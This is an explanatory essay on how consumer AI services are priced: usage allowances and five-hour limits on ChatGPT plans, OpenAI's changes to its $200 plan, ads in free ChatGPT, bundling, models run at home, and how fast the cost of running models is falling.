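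How far an allowance goes depends heavily on the model. For local tasks in Work and Codex, OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in a five-hour window with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 150 with GPT-6 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. The allowance therefore covers about seventy times as many messages with Luna, the smallest model, as with Astra. For any one model, the number of messages varies about ninefold with the task and settings. Failed jobs can also use up the allowance.

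Google and OpenAI both combine a five-hour limit with a weekly one, and a subscriber has to stay under both. Suppose a plan allows 100 units a week and 20 in any five-hour window. A subscriber who starts at nine on Monday morning and uses 20 units by ten has to wait until two in the afternoon. If the same thing happens in every window, the 100 units will be gone by Tuesday afternoon, and the subscriber will have to wait for the weekly reset even when a new five-hour window begins.

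OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for Plus on July 13, 2026, and brought it back on August 25, according to Notebookcheck. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, gave two reasons in comments quoted by tbreak. He said the limit smooths the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep the weekly allowance generous. It also stops casual users from accidentally using a week's allowance at once and not understanding why it ran out. The first reason is about cost, but the limit is an imprecise way to control it, because it prevents bursts by individuals but is the same at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon. Android Authority reported that subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans were exempt.

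When the allowance runs out, the service usually gets worse instead of stopping, much like a phone plan that slows data after a certain point. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that subscribers who exhaust the new shared allowance can still chat with Instant, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (2026). Subscribers who want more can wait, move to a bigger plan or buy credits. OpenAI also sells some subscribers an instant reset, which refills both the five-hour and the weekly allowance for Work and Codex and starts a new week. Buyers cannot save the reset for later.

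Companies can sell more expensive plans to people who keep reaching their usage limits. OpenAI's $100 plan, introduced in April 2026, offered five times as much Codex use as Plus, and its $200 plan offered twenty times as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) noted that both plans gave access to the same models, so the extra $100 bought only more use. Companies can also exclude expensive kinds of use. That same month, Anthropic stopped subscribers from running outside agent programs on their Claude allowances and began charging separately for that use.

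These limits all cap the loss on the heaviest users, but the average subscriber is profitable only if most people leave most of their allowance unused. SemiAnalysis estimates that Plus breaks even at 11.4% of the allowance, which suggests that OpenAI relies heavily on unused allowance.

### What happened to ChatGPT's $200 plan

OpenAI's $200 plan, Pro 200, shows how much a company can change a plan without changing its price. In the table, 100 represents the allowance for Work and Codex at the start of September 2026.

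| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Monthly price | New subscriber's allowance | Existing subscriber's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Sold the original plan | $200 | 100 | 100 |
| September 10 | Paused new sign-ups | $200 | Not on sale | 100 |
| September 29–30 | Announced a lower allowance and reopened sign-ups | $200 | About 50 | 100, falling to about 50 after October 29 |
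| October 29 | Canceled the cut and doubled the lower allowance | $200 | About 100 | 100 |

Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, reported that OpenAI had paused sign-ups for the plan because of what OpenAI called unprecedented demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. When it reopened sign-ups, OpenAI said it had lowered the allowance "to reflect our increasingly efficient models." Sottiaux put the new allowance at roughly half the old one, measured by what the same use would cost at API prices. To partly make up for the cut, he promised that the five-hour limit would not return to the plan. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported the cut together with OpenAI’s launch of the $500 plan on September 29.

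Existing subscribers were due to lose half their allowance at the end of October. On October 29, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was cancelling the cut and doubling limits on all three Pro plans. "We heard your kind feedback," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI explained that on Pro 200 only the lower allowance had doubled, to match the higher one, so long-standing subscribers just kept what they already had. Subscribers to the Plus plan got no increase.

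The subscription price stayed at $200 throughout, but someone who joined in early October paid about $4 for each unit in the table, while an existing subscriber paid $2. The price per unit for new subscribers doubled for a month and then halved.

OpenAI reasonably replied that its cheaper new models made each dollar of allowance go further. If the API price of the model someone used had halved, half the allowance would have bought as many tokens as before. That person's effective price would never have risen, and after October 29 the same $200 would have bought twice as many tokens as in early September. But a subscriber who needed a model whose price hadn't changed got half as many tokens when the allowance was halved, which made the same plan much more expensive for them.

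OpenAI can also change how it counts use. In late November it told subscribers that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, complained that the email gave no figures. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that subscribers could now reach their limits up to 40% faster. If that means each request uses 1.4 times as much allowance, the same fee buys about 29% less work (1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71).

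The monthly cost of a fixed set of jobs, say 300 everyday questions, five long documents and two agent tasks, would be a better measure than the sticker price. Government statisticians similarly record a price increase when a cereal maker shrinks the box and keeps the price. The cost is hard to measure for AI plans because, as McNeal noted, OpenAI doesn't publish its Pro allowances as numbers. Outsiders have to run tasks until they hit the limit, and do it again whenever the models or the rules change.

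### Is an allowance just a meter under another name?

A skeptic could fairly say that this is just a more complicated form of metering. OpenAI counts tokens, shows subscribers how much they have left, and sells more to those who run out. In some ways an allowance is worse for the customer than an electricity meter, because a kilowatt-hour is the same size from every supplier, while an AI company decides how much each request counts for and can change that amount later.

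The objection is right about heavy users, because someone who regularly moves up a plan or buys resets is paying by use, in fixed increments. It is much less convincing for everyone else. A person who uses 10% of the Plus allowance pays the same $20 as one who uses 90%, whereas under metered pricing their usage charges would differ ninefold. If the lighter user has a busy month and uses five times as much as usual, they still pay $20.

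An allowance also provides only some of what people like about flat fees. It works well as insurance against a surprise bill, since the worst outcome is a slower or weaker assistant. But it may not help people who dislike meters, because a display of remaining usage can make them just as anxious as a running total in dollars. The subscriber who told Reddit that a quarter of a five-hour allowance had gone in seven minutes was plainly watching their usage. An allowance will feel like a flat fee only if most people can forget the limit exists.

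The most useful figure would be the share of subscribers who reach a limit in an ordinary month. The plan would be flat for nearly everyone if that share were 3%, with the limit serving as a safeguard against extreme use. If it were 60%, the allowance would effectively set the price, and the $20 would be little more than a minimum purchase. It would also help to know the share of consumer revenue that comes from credits and resets, and how many people switch plans from month to month. OpenAI has published none of these figures. It says only that it expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now, though its spokesperson conceded that a few heavy users might run out sooner.

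Whether a plan is flat also depends on what happens when the subscriber reaches the limit. If the assistant falls back to a model that can still handle everyday questions, the subscriber has a flat-rate service with optional extras. If it stops until the subscriber pays more, or the company charges a card automatically, the plan works much like metering. Plus is still a flat plan for someone who mainly chats with Instant, but it is already closer to a metered one for someone who relies on Codex. The shared allowance also makes it more like a metered plan for people who use the reasoning models for ordinary conversation.

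## The case that most people will not pay a separate bill

More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users do not pay an AI company directly, so the choice between a meter and a flat fee does not affect them. Some people expect this to remain normal, with most people either paying nothing because advertisers cover the cost, or paying a few dollars as part of a bill for storage, shopping or a phone. They expect the $20 plan to survive for enthusiasts and people who use AI heavily at work.

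The simplest argument for this view is that free versions are good enough. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Kirby Plessas, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together, said the free versions were enough for most people. Free versions also keep improving. Free ChatGPT is now much better than the chatbot OpenAI charged $20 a month for in early 2023, so someone whose needs haven't changed since then has less reason to pay.

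Turley partly agrees. He said in the same story that OpenAI could quadruple its paying users, then about 50 million, but that subscribers would always be a minority. Quadrupling would bring the total to 200 million, or one in six of today's weekly users.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, with logged-in American adults on the free version and on Go, the $8 plan. Plus, Pro and the plans for workplaces and schools have no ads. Sam Altman had explained the decision in January by writing on X that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay," in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*.

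The ads are labeled and appear below an answer. Someone asking about recipes might see one for a meal kit. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see anyone's chats. It also said it would keep ads away from topics such as health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18.

Free users can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. In effect, free users who keep ads on accept them in exchange for a larger allowance. Go subscribers don't have this option. To avoid ads, they have to drop to the free version and turn ads off there, or pay $12 more for Plus.

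ChatGPT's advertising has become more commercial since the test began. In February OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first, but it now says on its help page that the ranking also depends on advertisers' bids. It is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT makes an image. Neither change breaks OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's ad revenue has grown quickly. In March the company claimed an annualized pace of $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the pace had reached $1 billion by August 31, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that it was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized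 Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that the higher figure might reflect a holiday peak. An annualized figure scales a recent period up to a full year, so the $2 billion is probably the better guide to an ordinary month.

Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If the 2026 figure means money received during the year, the company will probably fall far short of it. If ad revenue grew smoothly between the reported figures and then stayed at an annual rate of $3 billion through December, the total for the year would be only about $0.8 billion.

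### What a free user is worth

Subtracting paid subscriptions from weekly users leaves about 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT for free. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in $167 million a month, or 15 cents per free user. The table repeats the calculation for the holiday pace and for OpenAI's 2030 target. The last row uses the company's reported forecast that 220 million subscribers will make up 8.5% of users, which implies about 2.4 billion people who don't pay.

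| Annual ad revenue | Free users | Revenue per free user per month | Compared with $8 | Compared with $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (before the holidays) | 1.1 billion | $0.15 | 2% | 1% |
| $3 billion (after Cyber Monday) | 1.1 billion | $0.23 | 3% | 1% |
| $100 billion (2030 target) | 2.4 billion | About $3.50 | 44% | 18% |

These averages are rough because Go subscribers also see ads, while children, people who have turned ads off and people in countries without ads do not. If only half of free users could see ads, each of them would bring in 30 cents a month at the $2 billion pace. Revenue per user is also rising. Weekly users grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the two months to November 2, according to the research firm Sacra, while the pace of ad revenue doubled between the end of August and the holidays.

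Fifteen cents a month is tiny next to a subscription, but a light user also costs very little to serve. At the earlier example price of $10 per million tokens, it would pay for thirty 500-token answers, or one a day, and with a model a tenth as expensive, ten a day. Ads could plausibly cover ordinary chat fairly soon. They are far from covering agents, since a single $30 job would use up more than sixteen years of a free user's ad revenue.

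The worldwide average also understates what Americans could be worth to advertisers. In the last three months of 2023, Facebook took in about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, almost all of it from ads. That is nearly $23 a month, more than the price of ChatGPT Plus. But it was a holiday quarter, Facebook had spent well over a decade building its ad business, and its users scroll past many ads in a sitting, while ChatGPT shows one ad unit below an answer. The Facebook figure is evidence that ads can support a free service that is expensive to run in the United States, though perhaps not with as few ads as ChatGPT shows.

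### Would ads drive away subscribers?

A better free version could cost a company money if subscribers switch to it. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) tested this in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* by asking 306 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and pick the one they preferred. A control group chose between a free version with an older model and a $20 subscription with the latest one. The other group could also choose a free version with ads and the latest model.

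In the control group, 66% chose the free version and 34% the subscription. When ads were offered as a third option, 70% chose ads, 18% the plain free version and 12% the subscription. Even among people who already paid for an AI service, 55% preferred ads and 39% the subscription, though only 33 such people saw all three options.

For every 100 people, the control group's choices would bring in $674 a month in subscriptions, compared with $231 for the other group. To make up the difference, each of the 70 people who chose ads would have to generate about $6.30 a month, roughly forty times what a free ChatGPT user generates now. The real loss would almost certainly be smaller, because the choices were hypothetical. A third of the control group picked a $20 plan that only a small minority of people actually buy.

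The experiment also gave the ad-supported version the latest model, so its results don't show how many people would accept ads if the model were the same. OpenAI can protect its subscriptions by keeping better models and higher limits for people who pay.

In a second study, with 302 participants after exclusions, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla added a $10 plan with fewer ads and asked people to rate each option. Existing subscribers gave the ad-free $20 plan an average rating of 72 and the free plan with ads 40. The researchers conclude that offering two plans with ads keeps subscribers from downgrading. They may be right, but the comparison with the first study is weak evidence because two other things changed. The second study asked for ratings instead of a choice, and its free plan was worse, with an ad after every search and no access to new features. Either change could explain why subscribers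 preferred the ad-free plan.

The $10 plan with ads got the lowest average rating, 35. Yet Go, which now carries ads, was growing fast before it had them. People may say in a survey that they dislike a compromise and still buy it when it is the cheapest way to get higher limits.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company decides whether to attach an ad each time a free user asks a question. The ad earns money if the user stays to read the answer, but seeing many ads makes people more likely to leave for good. An ad-free answer earns nothing at the time, but it adds to the user's good experiences, and a user who has had enough of them subscribes.

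The company should show an ad when

R × P + β(W₁ − W₀) ≥ 0.

Here R is the ad revenue if the user reads the answer, and P is the probability that they do. W₁ is the user's expected future value to the company after an answer with an ad, and W₀ is that value after an answer without one. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company puts on the future. When ads damage the relationship, W₁ is below W₀, and ad revenue has to make up the difference.

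Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $8 a month to serve and never cancels. With a monthly discount factor β of 0.95, that subscriber is worth 12 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $240. If lost subscriptions are the only harm from ads, an ad that earns one cent is worth showing only if the company loses fewer than one subscription in about 23,000 answers (0.95 × 240 ÷ 0.01 = 22,800). That condition is hard to meet when the user is close to subscribing, but easy to meet when the user will never subscribe.

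The rule favors ads on questions that advertisers will pay a lot for, and ad-free answers for people who strongly dislike ads. Competition also favors ad-free answers, because an annoyed user can easily switch. Anthropic seems to be betting that such users will switch. MacRumors (2026) reported that the company had promised to keep Claude free of ads and had run a Super Bowl commercial criticizing OpenAI's plans.

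Zhang and colleagues then simulated 500 users over 20 periods, with users paying nothing until they chose to subscribe. Showing ads every time brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscriptions. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but the largest early losses, and the best policy showed ads some of the time. The results depend heavily on assuming that good free answers eventually turn people into subscribers. If most people will never pay, as this section's argument assumes, the company has much less to lose by showing them ads.

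### AI inside another bill

Companies can also add AI to something people already buy. Greg Portell of the consulting firm Kearney told NPR he thought this was likely because Americans are tired of subscriptions. He gave Amazon Prime and internet service as examples, and wondered whether employers might let staff use their work accounts at home as a perk.

Several large companies have already tried bundling. Google's $20 plan includes storage and a YouTube subscription, so a household that would have bought those anyway gets the AI for much less than $20. Amazon announced its AI assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025 at $19.99 a month but included it in Prime, which cost $14.99, so hardly anyone had a reason to buy it separately. Verizon was selling Google's $20 plan to its phone customers for $10 in 2025, and in October of that year the Indian carrier Reliance Jio began giving eligible customers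 18 months of the plan free.

The earlier example of Ann and Ben involved a bundle of two uses of the same assistant. Bundling AI with a different product can work the same way, and it also hides the price of the AI. Suppose Carla would pay $12 a month for storage and $3 for AI, while Dev would pay $4 for storage and $10 for AI.

| | Storage | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Carla would pay | $12 | $3 | $15 |
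| Most Dev would pay | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| Best price for the seller | $12 | $10 | $14 |
| Revenue | $12 | $10 | $28 |

Sold separately, the two products bring in $22, because Carla buys only storage and Dev buys only AI. The bundle sells to both and brings in $28. Carla now pays $2 more than she did for storage alone and gets an assistant she would not have bought at $10, so she might well describe the assistant as free.

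As with Ann and Ben, the bundle is more profitable only if costs are low, in this case less than $6 per customer for storage and AI together. Long agent jobs would cost more than that, so a company that bundles AI will probably include a basic version and charge extra for more.

Bundling can also make people pay for AI they don't want. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the personal version of Microsoft 365, its package of Word, Excel and other programs, and raised the US price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. The extra $3 is very cheap for an assistant, but a household that doesn't use Copilot gets nothing for it. Existing subscribers could keep an older plan without the AI, but Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had hidden this option from customers there.

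### Models that run at home

People can also avoid a bill by running a model on their own device. Since 2024, Apple has put a model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, on its newer phones. It handles small jobs such as summarizing messages and rewriting text. Laptops can do far more. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop and using it to interpret model weights, a more technical task than few households ask of a chatbot.

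The main limit is memory. Models are often compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.5 gigabytes and a 3-billion-parameter model needs 1.5. The conversation and the computer's other programs also need memory, so a 16-gigabyte laptop would struggle to run the larger model, and a typical phone could not hold it.

Once someone owns a computer that can run an AI model, each answer adds only a little to the electricity bill. But if the extra memory adds $400 to the price of a laptop, the same money would pay for 20 months of ChatGPT Plus. Memory has become scarcer and more expensive as AI data centers buy more of it, which makes running a model at home a worse deal. Data centers also use memory more efficiently because many people share it, while someone who uses an assistant on their own computer for half an hour a day leaves it idle 98% of the time.

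A home model has to compete with free ChatGPT as well as the $20 plan. It appeals most to people who want privacy or dislike ads. Everyone else will probably get on-device AI as a feature of their next phone or laptop, with its cost included in the price.

### Why free might not last

Many users dislike ads. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, analyzed 17,012 app store reviews of six AI assistants, written between September 2025 and May 2026. Software classified 91% of the reviews about advertising as negative, compared with 73% of those about subscription prices. But people rarely write a review to praise an ad, and someone who complains may keep using the app. OpenAI reported in March that few people dismissed its ads and that its measures of consumer trust had not changed. Those are the company's own measurements, but its weekly users have grown since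 then, which suggests that ads have not driven large numbers of people away.

Advertising works less well for agents. Jeff Hancock, who heads Stanford's Tech and Impact Policy Center, told NPR that a good personal assistant works in the background, so its user spends less time looking at a screen. An agent that watches apartment listings all month may send one short message, with room for one ad.

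A company could instead take a commission on what the agent buys. At 2%, a $1,000 vacation would bring in $20, as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus. But the company would have a financial reason to make the agent favor some hotels over others, and the user might never see the ones it rejected. A labeled ad below an answer is much easier to ignore. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers would be hard to extend to an agent that earns commissions.

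The most serious objection comes from OpenAI. Turley told NPR there will probably always be a free ChatGPT, but he would not promise a free version of its successor. He expects the successor to be an agent that looks for ways to improve people's lives while they are away from the screen, and it may cost too much to give away. Such an agent sounds a lot like OpenAI's dots, which Plus subscribers already have.

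OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo in early December that the company would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, noted that Brockman also said the free and cheap plans would stay. Features have often moved from paid plans to free ones as they became cheaper to run, so a delay may not be permanent. But if the best assistant always costs money for its first year or two, some people will always have a reason to subscribe.

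### What would settle it

The disagreement is partly about what people will regard as an ordinary assistant in a few years. If it is still mainly a chatbot, the case for a price of zero is already strong, and rising ad revenue would make it stronger. If most people come to expect an agent that works for them all day, it can be free only if agents become very cheap to run or someone finds a way to fund them that doesn't depend on screen time.

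A free version of dots with limits high enough to be useful would be better evidence for this view than another record month for ads. So would OpenAI figures showing that ads cover the cost of its free users in the United States. Ads on Plus would point to a mixed future in which people pay a monthly fee and also see ads, as many do with streaming.

The share of users who pay will also be useful evidence, but only if we know what they are paying for. If it stays below 10% while free versions gain agents, most people will have avoided a separate bill without giving up agents, but if it stays that low because agents remain behind a paywall, they will have avoided the bill by going without. Bundles will be replacing separate subscriptions if households that get AI with their phone plan or Prime membership cancel the ones they have. Carriers and AI companies could easily measure those cancellations,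 but they have little reason to publish the figures.

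## How fast the cost of running the models is falling

Whether a company can give agents away, or include them in a $20 plan, depends largely on what the models cost to run. The price of a given level of ability has been falling several-fold a year, though the price of the best model on sale sometimes rises.

### What a subscriber costs to serve

A subscriber's monthly cost is the tokens they use times the cost per token, plus overhead. Input and output tokens have different prices, so the sum is:

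cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + overhead

Input is everything the model processes before it replies, including the question, any documents and the conversation so far. Output is the reply and any reasoning that precedes it. Overhead includes payment fees and customer support.

Suppose someone sends 30 messages a day, or 900 a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That is 1.8 million input tokens and 450,000 output tokens a month. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the total cost is $8.10, with $3.60 for input and $4.50 for output. The company has $11.90 of a $20 monthly subscription left for everything else.

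At actual API prices, the same person's usage would cost 41 cents a month on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest current model, and $32.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra, its best.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Chat user's monthly cost | Latest price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember 1.1 (Meta) | $0.07 / $0.35 | $0.28 | Down 30% in December |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.41 | At least halved in September |
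| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.41 | Down 90% in October |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $3.04 | Due to double on January 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 / $10 | $8.10 | Halved in September |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2 / $10 | $8.10 | Reused input halved in October |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4 / $20 | $16.20 | Doubled on December 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 / $40 | $32.40 | Down 20% in November |
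| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 / $40 | $32.40 | Down 20% in November |

*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) gives the prices for Astra and Sol, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price for Luna. Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* list the prices of those companies' models. Meta's price comes from *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, December 8, 2026). *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported Anthropic's price cuts. The low Haiku price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer ones cost five times as much.

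The same chat habit can cost over a hundred times more on one model than on another. Fairly ordinary use of Fable costs $32.40, which is probably why Anthropic leaves it out of its $20 plan. Pro subscribers who buy credits to use Fable benefit directly from price cuts. A question that cost 4.5 cents on Fable 5 costs 3.6 cents on Fable 5.2.

These figures are API prices, which usually include a margin over what the company itself spends, though some companies may be selling at a loss. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) thinks Meta has priced its Muse Spark models near or below cost because it can make its money from ads. Prices can also change when running costs don't. The effective price of Google's Argon doubled on December 1 because Google ended a promotion that gave customers half their spending back in credits, not because the model became twice as expensive to run.

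In his interview with TSE, Smolin took the simple per-token prices that developers pay as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of profit. If he is right, API prices would be fairly close to cost. The inference is weak, though, because a simple price can include a large markup as easily as a small one.

Prices for open-weight models are a better check on cost. Any company can sell access to DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its price is unlikely to stay far above cost. At the $0.14 and $0.27 that Willison (2026) quoted in August, serving the chat user would cost 37 cents a month. So ordinary chat on a cheap model probably does cost well under a dollar a month.

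At that level, overhead such as web search starts to cost more than the tokens. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 web searches. If one message in ten needs a search, the chat user's 90 searches cost 90 cents, more than twice as much as all their tokens on Claude Haiku.

### How a model produces a reply, and how to make it cheaper

To answer a prompt, the chips first process all its tokens in parallel, since they are all available at once. They then generate the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token they read the model's parameters from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This is the main reason output tokens cost more than input tokens, five times as much for every model in the table.

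Serving many users together greatly lowers the cost per token. Suppose a model fills 100 gigabytes and a chip can read 5,000 gigabytes a second. Each pass through the model takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $17. If each pass instead produces a token for each of 50 users, the cost falls to about 33 cents. Real savings are smaller because the chip also has to read separate data for each conversation and, as users are added, eventually can't do the arithmetic fast enough.

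Sharing also slows each user down a little, and Anthropic's prices are consistent with this. The company charges double for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, and half price for batches of requests that can wait.

Companies also cut costs by reusing earlier computation. While generating a reply, the chips store intermediate results for the earlier tokens so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. A company can also keep those results between messages, which Anthropic calls prompt caching. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, cached input costs 10 cents per million tokens instead of $2. If 1,500 of the chat user's 2,000 input tokens came from the cache, and adding the other 500 to it cost $2.50 per million, the monthly cost would fall from $8.10 to $5.76. The cheaper of Anthropic's two caches lasts only five minutes, so it does little for someone who asks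 questions hours apart.

Rounding a model's parameters makes it cheaper to serve and helps it fit on a laptop. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole byte shrinks the 100-gigabyte model to 50 gigabytes and halves the time each pass takes. The answers get slightly worse, or much worse if the rounding goes too far.

Some models consist of many "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at once, or 5.5%. The chips still have to hold the whole model in memory, so the method suits a busy data center better than a laptop. Du also mentions speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

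Small models have improved partly because companies train them on text written by larger ones, a method called distillation. Microsoft trained Phi 4, which has only 14 billion parameters, largely on such text. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's score of 53% on a test of PhD-level science questions in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Phi 4's tokens cost 12 cents per million, compared with $7.50 for GPT-4o.

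Small models still tend to know less. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the first Muse Ember answered 21% of factual questions correctly, the lowest share among the similar models compared, and declined to answer 64%. Declining is better than making up an answer, but it won't satisfy a subscriber who wanted one.

A company can get around this by sending only the hard questions to a large model. If 80% of the chat user's messages went to GPT-6 Luna and 20% to GPT-6.2 Astra, the monthly cost would be $6.80 instead of $32.40.

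Newer chips also do more work per dollar, and companies can keep their existing chips busier. Running a rented chip 60% of the time instead of 30% halves the cost per token. Selling half-price batch jobs helps fill the hours when demand is low.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI published the best-known measurements in 2025. It took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks, found the cheapest models that could match them at later dates, and fitted a line through the prices. The price of a given score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year. For GPT-4's score on the science questions it fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, and the fitted rate was 40 times a year. (The first and last prices alone imply about 27 times.)

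The 900-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds because it appears to be extrapolated to a full year from only seven months. In the seven months before Phi 4, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell about 60-fold. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

According to Silicon Canals, the Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field, also gives a range of 9 to 900. Because the figures are identical, the index is almost certainly repeating Epoch's result and should not count as separate evidence.

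Epoch compared prices per token, which can mislead because newer models often reason at length before they answer. A model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by working out what each model cost to complete a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they estimated:

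log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time in years)

The score enters the equation on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The table gives results for the best-value models, which no earlier model beat on both score and price, and for all models in the data.

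| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| Fixing software bugs | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The researchers put the fall at 5 to 10 times a year, which is a much better guide than Epoch's range. The evidence is weakest for software, where they had only 13 best-value data points and can't rule out that prices rose. This gap matters because fixing software is the closest of the three tasks to the long agent jobs that make heavy users expensive to serve.

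The rate also depends on how good the model is. For the highest range of science scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, and for the lowest range by a factor of only 1.7. Models with basic ability were already cheap. In Epoch's data, which weights input and output prices three to one, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 18 cents per million tokens in February 2025. GPT-6 Luna costs 20 cents on the same basis. Luna is a far better model, but someone who was happy with Gemini 2.0 Flash has saved almost nothing since.

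Du's rates look much slower than the others because he tracked the prices of whole classes of model. He found that economy models halve in price every 1.1 years and mid-range ones every 1.55 years, which means their prices fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These rates apply to a buyer who always moves to the latest model in the same class, and who therefore gets better answers as well as a lower price. A buyer who wants only last year's ability can save more by moving down a class.

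Using fewer tokens can lower the price too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch's research, compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on a set of hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million, about a ninth as many. But GPT-5.2's output tokens cost $14 per million, compared with $4.40 for o4-mini, so the total cost fell by a factor of only 2.7, from about $189 to $70.

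The newest measurements come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and reports the average cost per task. On November 9, 2026, Muse Ember scored 36 at 14 cents a task. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same score and the same input and output prices but cost 41 cents a task. It used about three times as many output tokens, and its cached input cost more.

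A month later, Muse Ember 1.1 scored 41 at 8 cents. It used 96,000 output tokens a task, up from 84,000, but Meta had cut its token prices by 30% and its cached price by half. One company's update over four weeks can't establish a yearly rate, but it suggests that prices were still falling quickly at the end of 2026.

Benchmark costs also leave out the cost of failure. PitchBook estimated that, including the time people spend dealing with failures, a typical business task costs $2.56 to finish with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model it considered. Consumers could also end up paying more with a cheaper agent, for example if it books the wrong flight.

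### The price of the newest model

The price of the best models has fallen far more slowly than fivefold a year. On Epoch's three-to-one basis, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus cost $30 a year later. GPT-4o brought the price down to $7.50 in May 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now cost $16 each, even after 20% cuts, which is less than half GPT-4's price but about twice GPT-4o's.

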